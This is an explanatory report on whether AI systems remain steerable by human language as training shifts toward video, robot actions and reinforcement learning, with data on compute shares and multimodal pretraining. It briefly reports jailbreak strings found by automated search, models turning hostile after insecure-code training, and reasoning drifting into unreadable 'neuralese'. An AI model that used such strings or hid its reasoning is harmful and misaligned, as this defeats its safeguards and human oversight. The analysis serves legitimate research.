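# Whether AI systems stay addressable in human language as training shifts from text to video, action and reinforcement learning

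## What does it mean for an AI system to be addressable in language?

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to predict text, and people then use them through text. Users can give instructions in ordinary language, object to the result and get a different one. Developers can write rules in English and expect the model to roughly follow them. Researchers usually credit this to the vast amount of human writing that the models learn from. Developers now also train models on video, recordings of robot movements, and long runs of trial and error in which a program scores the results. It is an open question whether systems that learn increasingly from these sources will still respond to language as today's assistants do.

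An AI system has language addressability if what people tell it in ordinary human language changes what it does, and the change matches what the words mean.

### A test

The definition suggests an experiment in which we change only the words and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Suppose a robot arm faces a table with a cup and a bowl on it. We ask for the cup, restore the table exactly, and then ask for the bowl. An addressable arm picks up the cup the first time and the bowl the second. An arm that picks up the cup both times would still score perfectly on the first request, because the scene alone may have determined its movement. A success rate on one instruction is therefore weak evidence that an arm is addressable.

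Let s be the situation, w the words, and π(a | s, w) the probability that the system takes action a. Addressability requires that π(a | s, w) and π(a | s, w′) differ when w and w′ are requests for different things, and that each request makes the actions that fulfil it more likely. Rewording a request without changing its meaning should leave behaviour roughly the same.

A system can be sensitive to words without being addressable in language. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, discusses strings of near-gibberish that make chat models comply with harmful requests. Other researchers found these strings by automated search, and nothing in the strings' meaning explains why they change the models' behaviour so much.

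### Four abilities that can come apart

Understanding a sentence is the most basic ability people have in mind when they call a system addressable. A model that understands a sentence can answer questions about it, rephrase it or work out what follows from it. Obeying is a further step, because a model may understand "pick up the bowl" and still reach for the cup, as some robot models do.

A long written document can also shape a model's conduct in general. The best-known example is the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at over 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times that of Claude Opus 4.5's published system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. Anthropic trained the model on the document, and a user had coaxed Opus 4.5 into reciting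 it from memory before it was published. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, define a constitution as "a natural-language document that creates something", and they distinguish the helpfulness they want from "naive instruction-following". Where an instruction conflicts with the document, the document takes precedence. A model that refuses a user on those grounds is therefore still responding to language, because it is following words that someone else wrote earlier.

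The fourth ability is reasoning in readable language. Many current models write out a chain of thought, which is text a model produces for itself while working towards an answer, and people can read it to check what the model is doing. A model could lose this ability and keep the others. It would still understand and carry out requests, but its intermediate steps would drift into a private code that Marks and colleagues call "neuralese". Users would then find it harder to see why the model acted as it did, or to correct a mistake before it affected the answer.

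### How developers build these models

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts what comes next in documents from a huge collection. Doing this well takes knowledge. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, in an example from Marks and colleagues, a model needs the method of long multiplication. A model's human-text prior is the knowledge, concepts and habits it acquires by predicting human writing.

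Language models usually undergo reinforcement learning (RL) later in training. The model acts, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In RL with verifiable rewards, the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests.

Developers often use the KL divergence to limit how far RL moves a model from where it started. It measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a new distribution P and an old one Q, it is the sum, over every possible output x, of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). Suppose a model gave two possible next words even odds before training and gives them 90% and 10% afterward. The divergence is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. If nothing had changed, it would be zero. A developer can subtract a multiple of the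 divergence from the model's score, so that larger changes lower the score more. The divergence measures the size of a change but not whether the change did any damage.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Engineers usually build a VLA by attaching smaller parts, such as one that outputs movements, to a large pretrained VLM, called the backbone. They hope the robot will inherit the VLM's ability to interpret language and images.

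A world model predicts how a scene will change, often as video and often given an action. A machine with a good world model can plan by predicting what different actions would do before it takes any. A world model can work without words, and it can accept them as input only if its designers build in a way to do so.

### Agents without language, and agents with very little

Capable AI systems existed before LLMs, and most of them took no instructions. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) lists backgammon, Go, chess, poker, Stratego, Atari games, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Gran Turismo as games in which RL systems equalled or beat people. Some of these systems started from random parameters and learned only by playing themselves. Nobody could ask the chess program AlphaZero to play a gentler game against a child. The network had no input for such a request and no representation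 of a child, so its developers would have had to write a different reward and train it again.

Other researchers did try to teach agents to understand instructions from scratch. In 2018 Maxime Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues released BabyAI, a set of 19 levels in a simple grid world of rooms, doors, keys, balls and boxes. Each task came with a command, such as "go to the red ball", in "Baby Language", a small artificial subset of English. The agent knew no words at the start and had to learn from demonstrations or rewards what "red" meant. It needed hundreds of thousands of demonstrations to master tasks that a person would find trivial.

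A trained BabyAI agent passes the test of addressability within its grid world, because it walks to a different ball when someone changes "red" to "blue" in its instruction. But it has no general understanding of English. It could not act on a request to be quiet because someone is asleep in the next room. It would need more examples to learn each new word, and it has no human knowledge from which to guess the purpose of an unfamiliar request.

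### The case for the human-text prior

LLMs removed that burden almost by accident. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a November 2022 post, which he reproduced in a later thread (Karpathy, 2023), that earlier neural networks were special-purpose computers, each for one task. He described GPT as a general-purpose computer that people reconfigure as it runs, using programs written in natural language. In his talk *Software Is Changing (Again)* (Karpathy, 2025), he put it more briefly, saying "you program them *in English*".

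Marks and colleagues offer an explanation of why this works. Much human writing is about people who want things, believe things and respond to one another. Suppose Linda asks David to help her get a job that he secretly wants. Predicting the next line of that story requires some model of what each of them wants. Pretraining therefore teaches a network to simulate many characters, or personas, including how each would react to being asked, corrected or given a rule. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues write that human concepts appear to be the "native language" in which AI assistants operate. On this view, people can address the Assistant in English because the network built it from descriptions of characters whom others addressed in English.

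Anthropic relies on the same idea in Claude's constitution. Askell and colleagues use words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" there because Claude learned from so much human writing that they expect it to reason with human concepts by default. They add that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document.

In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of it doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Descriptions alone had changed the model's behavior, whereas training in BabyAI had required hundreds of thousands of demonstrations.

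Another result comes close to applying the addressability test to training itself. Models trained to insert security flaws into code in reply to ordinary requests can start to express hostile wishes towards humanity in unrelated conversations. When researchers kept essentially the same code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the broad hostility did not appear. The new wording changed the outcome in the way a reader would expect, since writing insecure code on request is no sign of malice.

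Evidence from inside the networks also suggests that later training reuses the concepts that pretraining built. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into separate features, typically still work when researchers fit them to a pretrained model and then apply them to the finished assistant. Marks and colleagues concede that this finding may make their theory look stronger than it is, because researchers will mostly find features left over from pretraining if those are easier to interpret than new ones.

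It is much less certain how long this reuse will last. The three expect that as developers scale up later training, models will come to resemble their pretrained versions less. They also think personas might no longer fit easily if models had to handle data that humans have no sense for, such as readings from industrial sensors. Their impression is that the theory did not become a worse guide during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they offer no measurement. One of their reasons for expecting reuse is that developers do not train assistants to emit "strange text outputs that decode into motions of robotic arms and pistons". Some VLAs do work this way, writing out each movement as a string of tokens, so the argument does not automatically carry over from chat assistants to robots.

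### The case against relying on human text

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, think that human data is nearly exhausted as a source of progress. They argue that an agent that imitates people can reach human competence in many things but cannot discover what people do not know, and that it inherits their errors. A machine trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might explain the physical world by spirits. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, and expect this experience to produce far more data than people have ever written. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics that started from around a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million of its own.

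Two parts of this programme bear directly on addressability. Current LLMs have what Silver and Sutton call human-privileged channels, which take in text from a user and send text back. Animals have no such channel and hear one another with the same ears they use for every other sound. If agents become more like animals in this respect, an instruction will be one more event in the environment, and the agent will attend to it only as far as experience has taught it that doing so brings reward. Silver and Sutton also find it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for computation, and expect self-taught systems to find more efficient ones. They accept that this may make the systems harder to interpret.

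Silver and Sutton still want people to be able to direct agents. In their sketch, a user states a goal such as "improve my fitness", and a separate neural network turns it into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent learns to maximise that reward, and the user's later satisfaction or annoyance adjusts the reward. Words would still govern the system, but indirectly, by setting what the agent learns to pursue, and a correction might take effect only after further learning. The scheme also needs some component that already knows what "fitness" means to a person. Silver and Sutton do not specify where it would learn this, though human text is the obvious candidate.

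Silver's new company goes further than the essay. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital, describes a plan to scale up RL with no pretraining and no human data. Such an agent would start with no knowledge of language, as AlphaZero and the BabyAI agents did.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has a different objection to text, which is that it carries too little information about the physical world. In slides for a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) compared the amount of data an LLM and a young child take in. An LLM typically trains on about 30 trillion tokens at 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which a person would need 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, with 2 million optic nerve fibres each carrying about a byte per second, for a total of 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The child has taken in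 more data than the LLM, nearly all of it without words. Brown University (2026) reported that LeCun regards LLMs as essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He has founded AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion, to build world models from video and other sensor data.

Byte counts are a poor measure of what a learner gets from data, since successive moments of vision largely repeat one another. LeCun's slide also leaves out that four-year-olds can follow instructions after hearing comparatively little language. Even if somebody had talked to the child at 150 words a minute through all 16,000 waking hours, the total would be about 144 million words, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 20 trillion in LeCun's figure for an LLM. So a mind can learn mostly from its senses and still be thoroughly addressable. This is limited reassurance for anyone worried about the shrinking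 share of text, because children have brains that evolved among speakers and spend those years with people who care whether they listen, and the BabyAI agent had neither advantage.

The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Silver, Sutton and LeCun argue that machines will have to learn from something richer than text to become much more capable. Marks and colleagues explain why today's assistants respond to human concepts, and they allow that this could change. Both could be right, in which case we would have the least reason to expect the most capable systems to respond to human concepts.

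### Three ways to lose it

A system could lose addressability if text makes up a smaller share of its training data. Video and sensor data may compete with text for the network's limited capacity and the developer's limited budget, so the human-text prior may form more weakly from the start. However, a developer can also lower the share of text by adding a large amount of video without removing any text, which may do no harm.

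Overwriting happens later, to a model that has already learned language well. Further training on different data adjusts the same connections that store the model's earlier abilities, and those abilities can decay unless the new data or the scoring protects them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A common defence is co-training, which mixes some of the original kind of data, such as pairs of images and text, into the new training.

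In disuse, the model still understands language, but its training gives it no reason to act on what it understands. If every kitchen scene in a robot's training data comes with the same task, the robot can get a perfect score using only the image, and it may never learn to use the instruction. Reasoning can also become unreadable when the reward depends only on the final answer, because that reward doesn't encourage the model to keep its steps readable.

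All three failures can look the same from outside, because in each case the machine does not do what it was told. Asking the model, and earlier versions of it, what the instruction means in plain text helps to separate them. If the model answers correctly but acts the same way whatever the instruction, the fault is disuse, and adding more text to pretraining will probably not fix it. If it answers wrongly but an earlier version answered well, later training has overwritten something. If no version ever answered well, the likely cause is the original mix of data.

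## How much of frontier training is no longer human text?

The answer depends on whether we measure a model's training data, the compute spent on training, or how much the model learns. Suppose a developer trains a model on ten trillion tokens of web pages, then spends the same amount of compute on RL with a few hundred thousand programming problems. Human text makes up nearly all of the data but half of the compute. Almost everything the model learned still came from the web pages, as a calculation below shows.

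Training data other than human text includes both video and robot movements, which contain little or no language, and text written by other AI models, which is still language. Developers' figures often don't clearly separate these two kinds of data.

### The share of data

Some leading models still learn from text alone. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' parameters, trained the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 and 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents such as scientific papers. The company filtered out mass-produced, software-generated web pages to avoid degrading the model.

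Most other flagship models also take in images, audio and video. The EU's AI Act requires their developers to publish a summary of the training content, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the official template asks only for broad size ranges, to protect trade secrets. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports the top range in every category: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* found the same four answers for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. The top range for text has no upper limit and also includes SmolLM3-3B, an open model with only three billion parameters.

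Nobody can work out a percentage from these answers, because hours of video do not convert into tokens at a fixed rate. If a developer samples one frame a second and encodes each frame as 100 tokens, a million hours of video comes to 360 billion tokens, which is less than 4% of the size of a 10-trillion-token text dataset. At ten frames a second and 300 tokens a frame, the same footage comes to nearly 11 trillion tokens, more than the text.

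Some of the video may reach the model as text rather than pictures. OpenAI describes Astra as a model that outputs text, and writes that it represented Astra's audiovisual material "in part through transcripts, captions, or metadata". An hour-long cookery programme might therefore enter the training data as a transcript of a few thousand words. Google (2026), in its summary for Gemini 3 Pro, describes video data as sequences of image frames, sometimes with sound, which suggests that more of the footage reaches the model.

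A few developers give a single token total for all types of training data. According to Willison, Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Willison found almost nothing of interest in the company's documentation of that data. According to Maynard, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model on about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens. We can't work out the share of text from either total.

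Models are also writing more of the training text. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and some unreleased models to write training examples for Astra, including examples of following instructions. It does not disclose how many examples they wrote. Such text could strengthen a model's response to language, since models can generate clear instructions in large quantities, but it derives from human writing only indirectly, through the models that produced it.

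### The share of compute

Developers usually report compute for post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, including RL and fine-tuning on worked examples. DeepSeek gives figures in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains its own coding models, gives them in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) and on its product page for the later Composer 2.5. Outsiders have estimated the figures for some other models. The research group Epoch AI estimated them for GPT-4.5. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) gives estimates for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen models, but no derivation.

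| Model | Post-training compute, relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 0.2% | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| GPT-4.5 (early 2025) | about 1% | estimate by Epoch AI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | under 5% at launch | estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Qwen models (as of January 2026) | about 5% | estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | over 10% | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
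| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | over 100% | Cursor |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | about 570%, including some further pretraining | calculated from the 85% share that Cursor reports |

DeepSeek's figures make the cleanest comparison because they come from one company. DeepSeek used 2.664 million GPU hours to pretrain V3 and 5,000 for post-training. A year later, its ratio of post-training to pretraining compute had risen at least fiftyfold. DeepSeek argued that open models had fallen behind on hard tasks partly because their developers used too little compute for post-training.

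Cursor's much higher figures cover more than RL. Cursor reported that Composer 1.5 took more post-training than pretraining, which people sometimes cite as a claim about RL alone. RL probably accounts for most of that post-training, since Cursor built the model by scaling up RL twentyfold on the same pretrained base. For Composer 2.5, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, and its 85% figure covers "additional training and RL", including some continued pretraining, in which the model still learns by predicting the next token. Cursor also makes specialised coding models and doesn't pay for pretraining when it uses a base that another company has released, so its ratios may not apply to a laboratory building a general assistant from scratch.

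OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to have published no figure for RL's share of training compute in their current flagships, and the EU template covers content rather than compute. Indirect evidence suggests the share is substantial at OpenAI. Kourabi and Patel report that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so post-training produced about 18 months of progress. They think Google spent more on post-training for Gemini 3 than for its predecessor, but still little compared with other laboratories. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data to several developers, says RL makes up more than half of its training work, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. That share of one supplier's business could grow quickly even if RL's share of compute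 did not.

Even a developer with full records would have to decide what to count. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a fully open model, reports that post-training took about nine days, including several runs of each stage to find good settings. Pretraining still took most of the GPU hours. Hardware does less arithmetic per hour in RL because the model spends much of the time generating attempts, so RL's share is larger when measured in dollars than in operations. These ratios describe only the final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that such runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Experiments, synthetic data and other research took up the rest.

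DeepSeek's latest method makes the share of training that is no longer human text even harder to measure. For V4, DeepSeek used RL to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. It then trained one model to imitate all the specialists, which replaced the combined RL stage used for V3.2. Much of the released model's behaviour therefore comes from RL done on other models.

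### The share of what a model learns

Compute is a poor guide to how much a model learns, because RL with a single final score provides far less information per token than pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He measures this information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

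In pretraining, a model predicts each token and then sees the correct one. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. A trained model gains less than that from each token, because it can often guess the next one from the context. Ord estimates the gain at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

A model working on a difficult programming task might write a million tokens before a program marks the result as a pass or a fail. If the model passes with probability p, the mark carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. The maximum is one bit, at p = 0.5. The figure falls to 0.47 bits at p = 0.9 and 0.08 at p = 0.99, because a model that nearly always passes learns little from passing again. A million-token attempt therefore yields at most a millionth of a bit per token, about three million times less than pretraining. With attempts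 of 10,000 tokens, which Ord considers typical of early reasoning models, the yield per token is still about 30,000 times less.

For a model of DeepSeek-V4's size, pretraining on 33 trillion tokens at 3 bits each provides about 100 trillion bits, or 12 terabytes. If the developer generated another 33 trillion tokens in RL attempts of a million tokens each, the marks for those 33 million attempts would contain at most 33 million bits, or about 4 megabytes. By this measure, nearly everything the model learned would come from pretraining, even though RL used as many tokens.

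These are ceilings, and developers can raise the one on RL. Ord notes that partial credit can carry more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract much more from it. Developers have since also increased the signal per attempt by giving feedback on individual tokens. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in which one bad step barely affects the final score. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, Cursor inserts a written reminder of the available tools at that point and records how it changes the model's probabilities for its next tokens. Cursor then trains the model to move towards those probabilities without the reminder. This provides a signal at each token of that step, based on how the model itself interprets an English sentence. DeepSeek-V4's imitation of its specialists also supplies a signal at every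 token.

Some bits also matter more than others. As Ord points out, much of what pretraining teaches matters little, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. But a few bits can greatly change how a model behaves by selecting among things it can already do. One bit is enough to settle whether a pretrained model writes in English or French, and 20 bits can pick one of a million equally likely ways of behaving. If Marks and colleagues are right that later training mostly selects and refines a character that pretraining made available, RL could change an assistant's conduct thoroughly while teaching it very little.

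The calculation also doesn't limit how much RL can damage a model's knowledge of language. Enough random noise added to a network's parameters would destroy the model's grasp of English, even though the noise contains no information about anything. Ord's argument therefore gives good reason to think that human text still supplies most of what a language model knows about language, but almost no reason to think that RL leaves that knowledge intact or in use.

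Ord instead concluded from the calculation that RL produces deep but narrow skills, and that models will gain fewer unexpected abilities as developers rely on it more. He has also argued that RL gives poor returns on compute, based largely on a chart OpenAI published for o1. In that chart, 100 times more RL raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times more compute when answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the public data on RL scaling is thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's compute axis, there are few data points, and better algorithms have probably improved the returns since. These objections concern the returns on compute and don't affect the count of bits.

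### Reinforcement learning on language models runs on text

RL can take up a larger share of training without reducing the share that is language. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, search and other agent tasks as its specialist domains, and its developers generated more than 1,800 task environments and 85,000 prompts for the agent training. The model reads each task as text, writes out its reasoning, code and tool requests, and reads the replies. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists the prompts and preference data from RL under text.

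Kourabi and Patel describe how engineers build a typical coding task. They take a change that programmers made to a public project, keep the written description of the problem, and restore the code to its state before the change. The model must write a new fix, which succeeds if the tests that failed before now pass and no others break. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2. People wrote the project and the description, but the model writes the reasoning and the fix. This training contains a lot of language, but the tests check only whether the code works, not whether a person could follow the model's reasoning. DeepSeek also rewarded consistent language and penalized length on its reasoning and agent tasks, so the score depended partly on how the model wrote.

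Other environments imitate office software. Suppliers copy websites for about $20,000 each so that agents can practise clicking through them, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Some of the input may be visual, but the task is still given as a written prompt, and the agent acts through short commands, such as to click at a given position or type a given phrase. Engineers can also combine a code editor with a copy of the messaging program Slack and send the agent a change of plan halfway through its work. An agent that ignored the message would build the wrong feature, so a well-designed test would reward agents for responding to language, which AlphaZero-style chess training does not do.

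### Separate models for video and robots

Developers also spend heavily on video models that are separate from their chat assistants. Denain and Wu estimate that Hailuo 02, a video generator from the Chinese company MiniMax, accounted for about 40% of the company's training compute for 2025. Their central estimate of its cost is $18 million, with a 90% confidence interval of $5 million to $51 million. A company can devote much of its compute to video without changing what its language models are trained on. Video can crowd out or overwrite language only if the same network is trained on both.

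Many video and robot models have no official size range for their training data. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* collects 80 of the EU summaries and lists 46 models that the lab judged were legally required to have a summary but for which it could not find one. These include OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1, which generate video, and Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5.

Counting only hours of robot recordings would understate how much text went into training a robot model. A vision-language-action model built on a pretrained vision-language model starts with whatever that model learned from text, which may run to trillions of tokens.

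## Does adding video to pretraining weaken a model's language?

Adding video to a fixed amount of text barely changes how well small models predict text. Replacing text with pictures does more harm, and the harm grows quickly once text falls below about a third of the data. Most of the evidence dates from 2026, when several teams trained single networks on text and visual data from the start and compared them with networks trained only on text.

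### One network for text and video

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), a team from Meta and New York University that included LeCun, ran the most direct test in *Beyond Language Modeling*. They started with random parameters. If they had started with a finished language model, as many developers do, they could not have separated what the model learned from joint training from what it already knew.

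Their network reads text and pictures as one sequence. A separate, fixed image encoder turns each picture into 256 tokens. The team sampled video at one frame per second, so 520 billion video tokens equal about 560,000 hours of video.

For text, the network predicts each next token. For pictures, it uses flow matching, a method of learning to turn random noise into an image. Let z be the encoded picture and ε random noise of the same size. During training, the network receives the blend (1 − t)ε + tz, where t is a random number between 0 and 1. It must predict z − ε, the direction from the noise to the picture, and the picture loss is the squared error of that prediction. To produce a new frame, the network starts from noise and takes 25 small steps in the directions it predicts. The team trained the network to reduce the text loss plus three times the picture loss. A change that made text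 prediction worse could therefore still lower the total if it improved picture prediction enough.

Tong and colleagues measured language by perplexity, the exponential of the average text loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 13 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely ones. They tested each model on web pages held out from the main source of training text, and on an in-house collection called Notes, which resembles the training text less.

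### Plain video and captioned pictures

The baseline model was trained on 520 billion tokens of text alone. Other models were trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. For one model, this was video without text. For another, it was captioned pictures from the web. For a third, it was a mixture of video, captioned pictures and video labelled with actions, such as a robot's movements through a building.

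On the web pages, the model trained with plain video predicted text slightly better than the baseline. The model with the full mixture did slightly worse than the baseline, and the one with captioned pictures did worst. On Notes, all of them did somewhat worse than the baseline, in the same order. Tong and colleagues call this a minor trade-off. It deserves some attention here because what people type to an assistant often looks little like a web page.

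The data containing words harmed language more than the data without any. Tong and colleagues suspect that captions pull the model's predictions towards an unusual style of writing. To check, they used a text-embedding model to turn 100,000 samples from each source into vectors, then measured the cosine distance between the sources' average vectors, which is zero when two vectors point the same way. Ordinary web captions were 0.196 from the web pages, captions from the picture agency Shutterstock 0.215, and captions rewritten by an AI model 0.286. Models trained on the more distant captions predicted text worse, especially on Notes. This supports the explanation, but the comparison covers only three caption sources, and the Shutterstock captions also came with different pictures from the other two.

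*More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) separated the effect of pictures from that of captions more cleanly. It compared pairs of models that read identical text, captions included, in the same order. One model in each pair saw the pictures, while the other saw blank padding of the same length. At equal compute, their losses on ordinary text differed by between −0.095% and +0.128%, with an average close to zero, and their scores on 15 language benchmarks were level overall. The pictures helped with spatial problems posed entirely in words, such as planning how to stack blocks. The largest model scored 44.3% when trained with pictures and 39.9% when trained without them.

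These models had an easier task than a video generator, however, because their training loss covered only text. They could use a picture to help predict its caption without having to predict the picture. Tong and colleagues' network had to predict frames, which should compete more strongly with language for its capacity.

In August, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (Han and colleagues, 2026) reported on models trained on 50 billion tokens of text and 50 billion tokens of images, which they learned to generate. These models predicted text slightly worse than a model trained on the text alone. Their text perplexity was 0.052 higher with video frames and 0.075 higher with natural photographs. Differences this small could be chance. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026), repeating runs with different random seeds changed the loss by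 up to 0.3%, which at a perplexity of 16 is a perplexity difference of about 0.13. So it's unclear from these experiments whether plain video slightly helps or slightly hurts text prediction.

Han and colleagues also tried pictures of a single solid colour, and these lowered text perplexity by 0.211, a bigger improvement than anyone has reported from real video in a comparable run. Such pictures contain no knowledge of the world that could help a model understand a sentence. Whatever caused the improvement, it makes the small gain from video in Tong and colleagues' experiment weak evidence that learning about the world from video improves a model's language.

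Training on text helps vision much more clearly than training on visual data helps language. Han and colleagues fixed the visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. With each addition, the models answered questions about pictures better and generated images that matched their prompts more closely. When the amount of text was fixed instead, adding captioned pictures slightly lowered language scores, and adding images for the models to generate made little difference. Even a developer who cared only about pictures would have a reason to keep plenty of text in the training data.

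### Separate capacity inside the network

Whether text and pictures compete depends partly on which parameters they share. In each layer of a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, an attention step passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token by itself. When Tong and colleagues gave text and pictures separate feed-forward networks, text perplexity fell from 15.93 to 15.13, even though each token still passed through the same number of parameters.

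Mixture-of-experts layers take this further by replacing the one feed-forward network with many small ones, called experts, and a router that learns to send each token to a few of them. In one of Tong and colleagues' models, each layer had 256 experts and used 16 per token, so the model used only 1.5 billion of its 13.5 billion parameters at a time. Training on a picture mostly changes the experts that the router chose for it. If text tokens rarely go to those experts, the change can do little harm to how the model handles text.

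The team checked whether the router had divided the work this way by counting how often it sent text and image tokens to each expert. They called an expert a text expert if it received text tokens more than three times as often as image tokens, and a vision expert in the reverse case. Most were text experts, although only half the training data was text and the training method encouraged the router to use all experts equally. Text experts dominated the early layers, and vision and mixed experts became more common in later layers.

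To locate the competition, Han and colleagues used real text and solid-colour pictures, and separated the parts of the layer that process them, one at a time. With everything shared, the pictures raised text perplexity by 0.272. With separate feed-forward networks, they lowered it by 0.211. Separating attention as well reduced that benefit to 0.045, and separating everything removed it. The competition seems to arise mainly in the feed-forward networks, while the benefits depend on attention, where text and image tokens can influence one another.

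Vision also seems to need parameters of its own. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) compared models with parameters reserved for images to models that sent images straight into the shared network. The reserved parameters clearly improved answers about images and left language scores about the same. The advantage for vision persisted when the team added images to an already pretrained language model.

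Mixture-of-experts layers do not remove the competition altogether. When Tong and colleagues compared models trained with 10²¹ arithmetic operations, these layers improved both the multimodal and the text-only model, but they improved the text-only model more. Among ordinary dense models, which use all their shared parameters for every token, the multimodal model did slightly better on web pages, with a perplexity of 13.3 against 13.6 for the text-only model. Among mixture-of-experts models, it did slightly worse, with 12.3 against 12.0.

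Khandelwal and colleagues found interference in mixture-of-experts models too. They ran 268 experiments with text, images and audio, on models with up to 8.3 billion parameters, and fitted a formula for the loss on each kind of data. For text, the formula replaces the model's actual size N with an effective size N·exp(c(1 − h)), where h is the share of text in the training data. If c is negative, reducing the share of text has the same effect as shrinking the model. A similar factor discounts the value of each text token according to what else is in the mixture. In the fits, text and images interfered with each other, while audio had a negligible effect on both.

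The same formula gives some reason for optimism about large models. The penalty for sharing parameters multiplies a term that shrinks as N grows, so it would have little effect on a sufficiently large model. But Khandelwal and colleagues built this decline into the formula, and their largest models are far smaller than commercial ones.

### How much visual data a larger model wants

As training compute increases, the best amount of vision data may grow faster than the best amount of text. Tong and colleagues trained dense models of various sizes at several compute budgets to find the size with the lowest loss at each. Training compute C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so a developer who increases C must decide how to divide the increase between a larger model and more data. The best N grew as C^0.47 for text and C^0.37 for vision, while the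 best D grew as C^0.53 for text and C^0.63 for vision.

These exponents together give the optimal amount of training data, D, for a model with N parameters. For text, D grows as N to the power 0.53/0.47, or about 1.13. For vision, the power is 0.63/0.37, or about 1.70. The optimal ratio of visual data to text data therefore grows as N^0.57. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters multiplies this ratio by 100^0.57, or about 14, and going from 1 billion to 1 trillion multiplies it by about 51.

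Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters did best with equal numbers of text and visual tokens. A model with 100 billion would do best with 14 visual tokens for every text token, so text would make up only 7% of its data. It would still need about 180 times as much text as the small model, along with about 2,500 times as much visual data. The share of text can fall steeply even as the amount of text grows. Language is at risk only if the developer cannot train on that much data and cuts the text to make room. Tong and colleagues point out that the alternatives are to leave vision undertrained or to use more compute on language than it needs.

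This problem is milder in mixture-of-experts models. Their fitted exponents for data are 0.59 for text and 0.64 for vision, so the ideal ratio of vision data to text data grows as about N^0.34, where N now counts only the parameters used for each token. The ratio would rise about 5-fold as N grows from 1 billion to 100 billion, and about 10-fold from 1 billion to 1 trillion.

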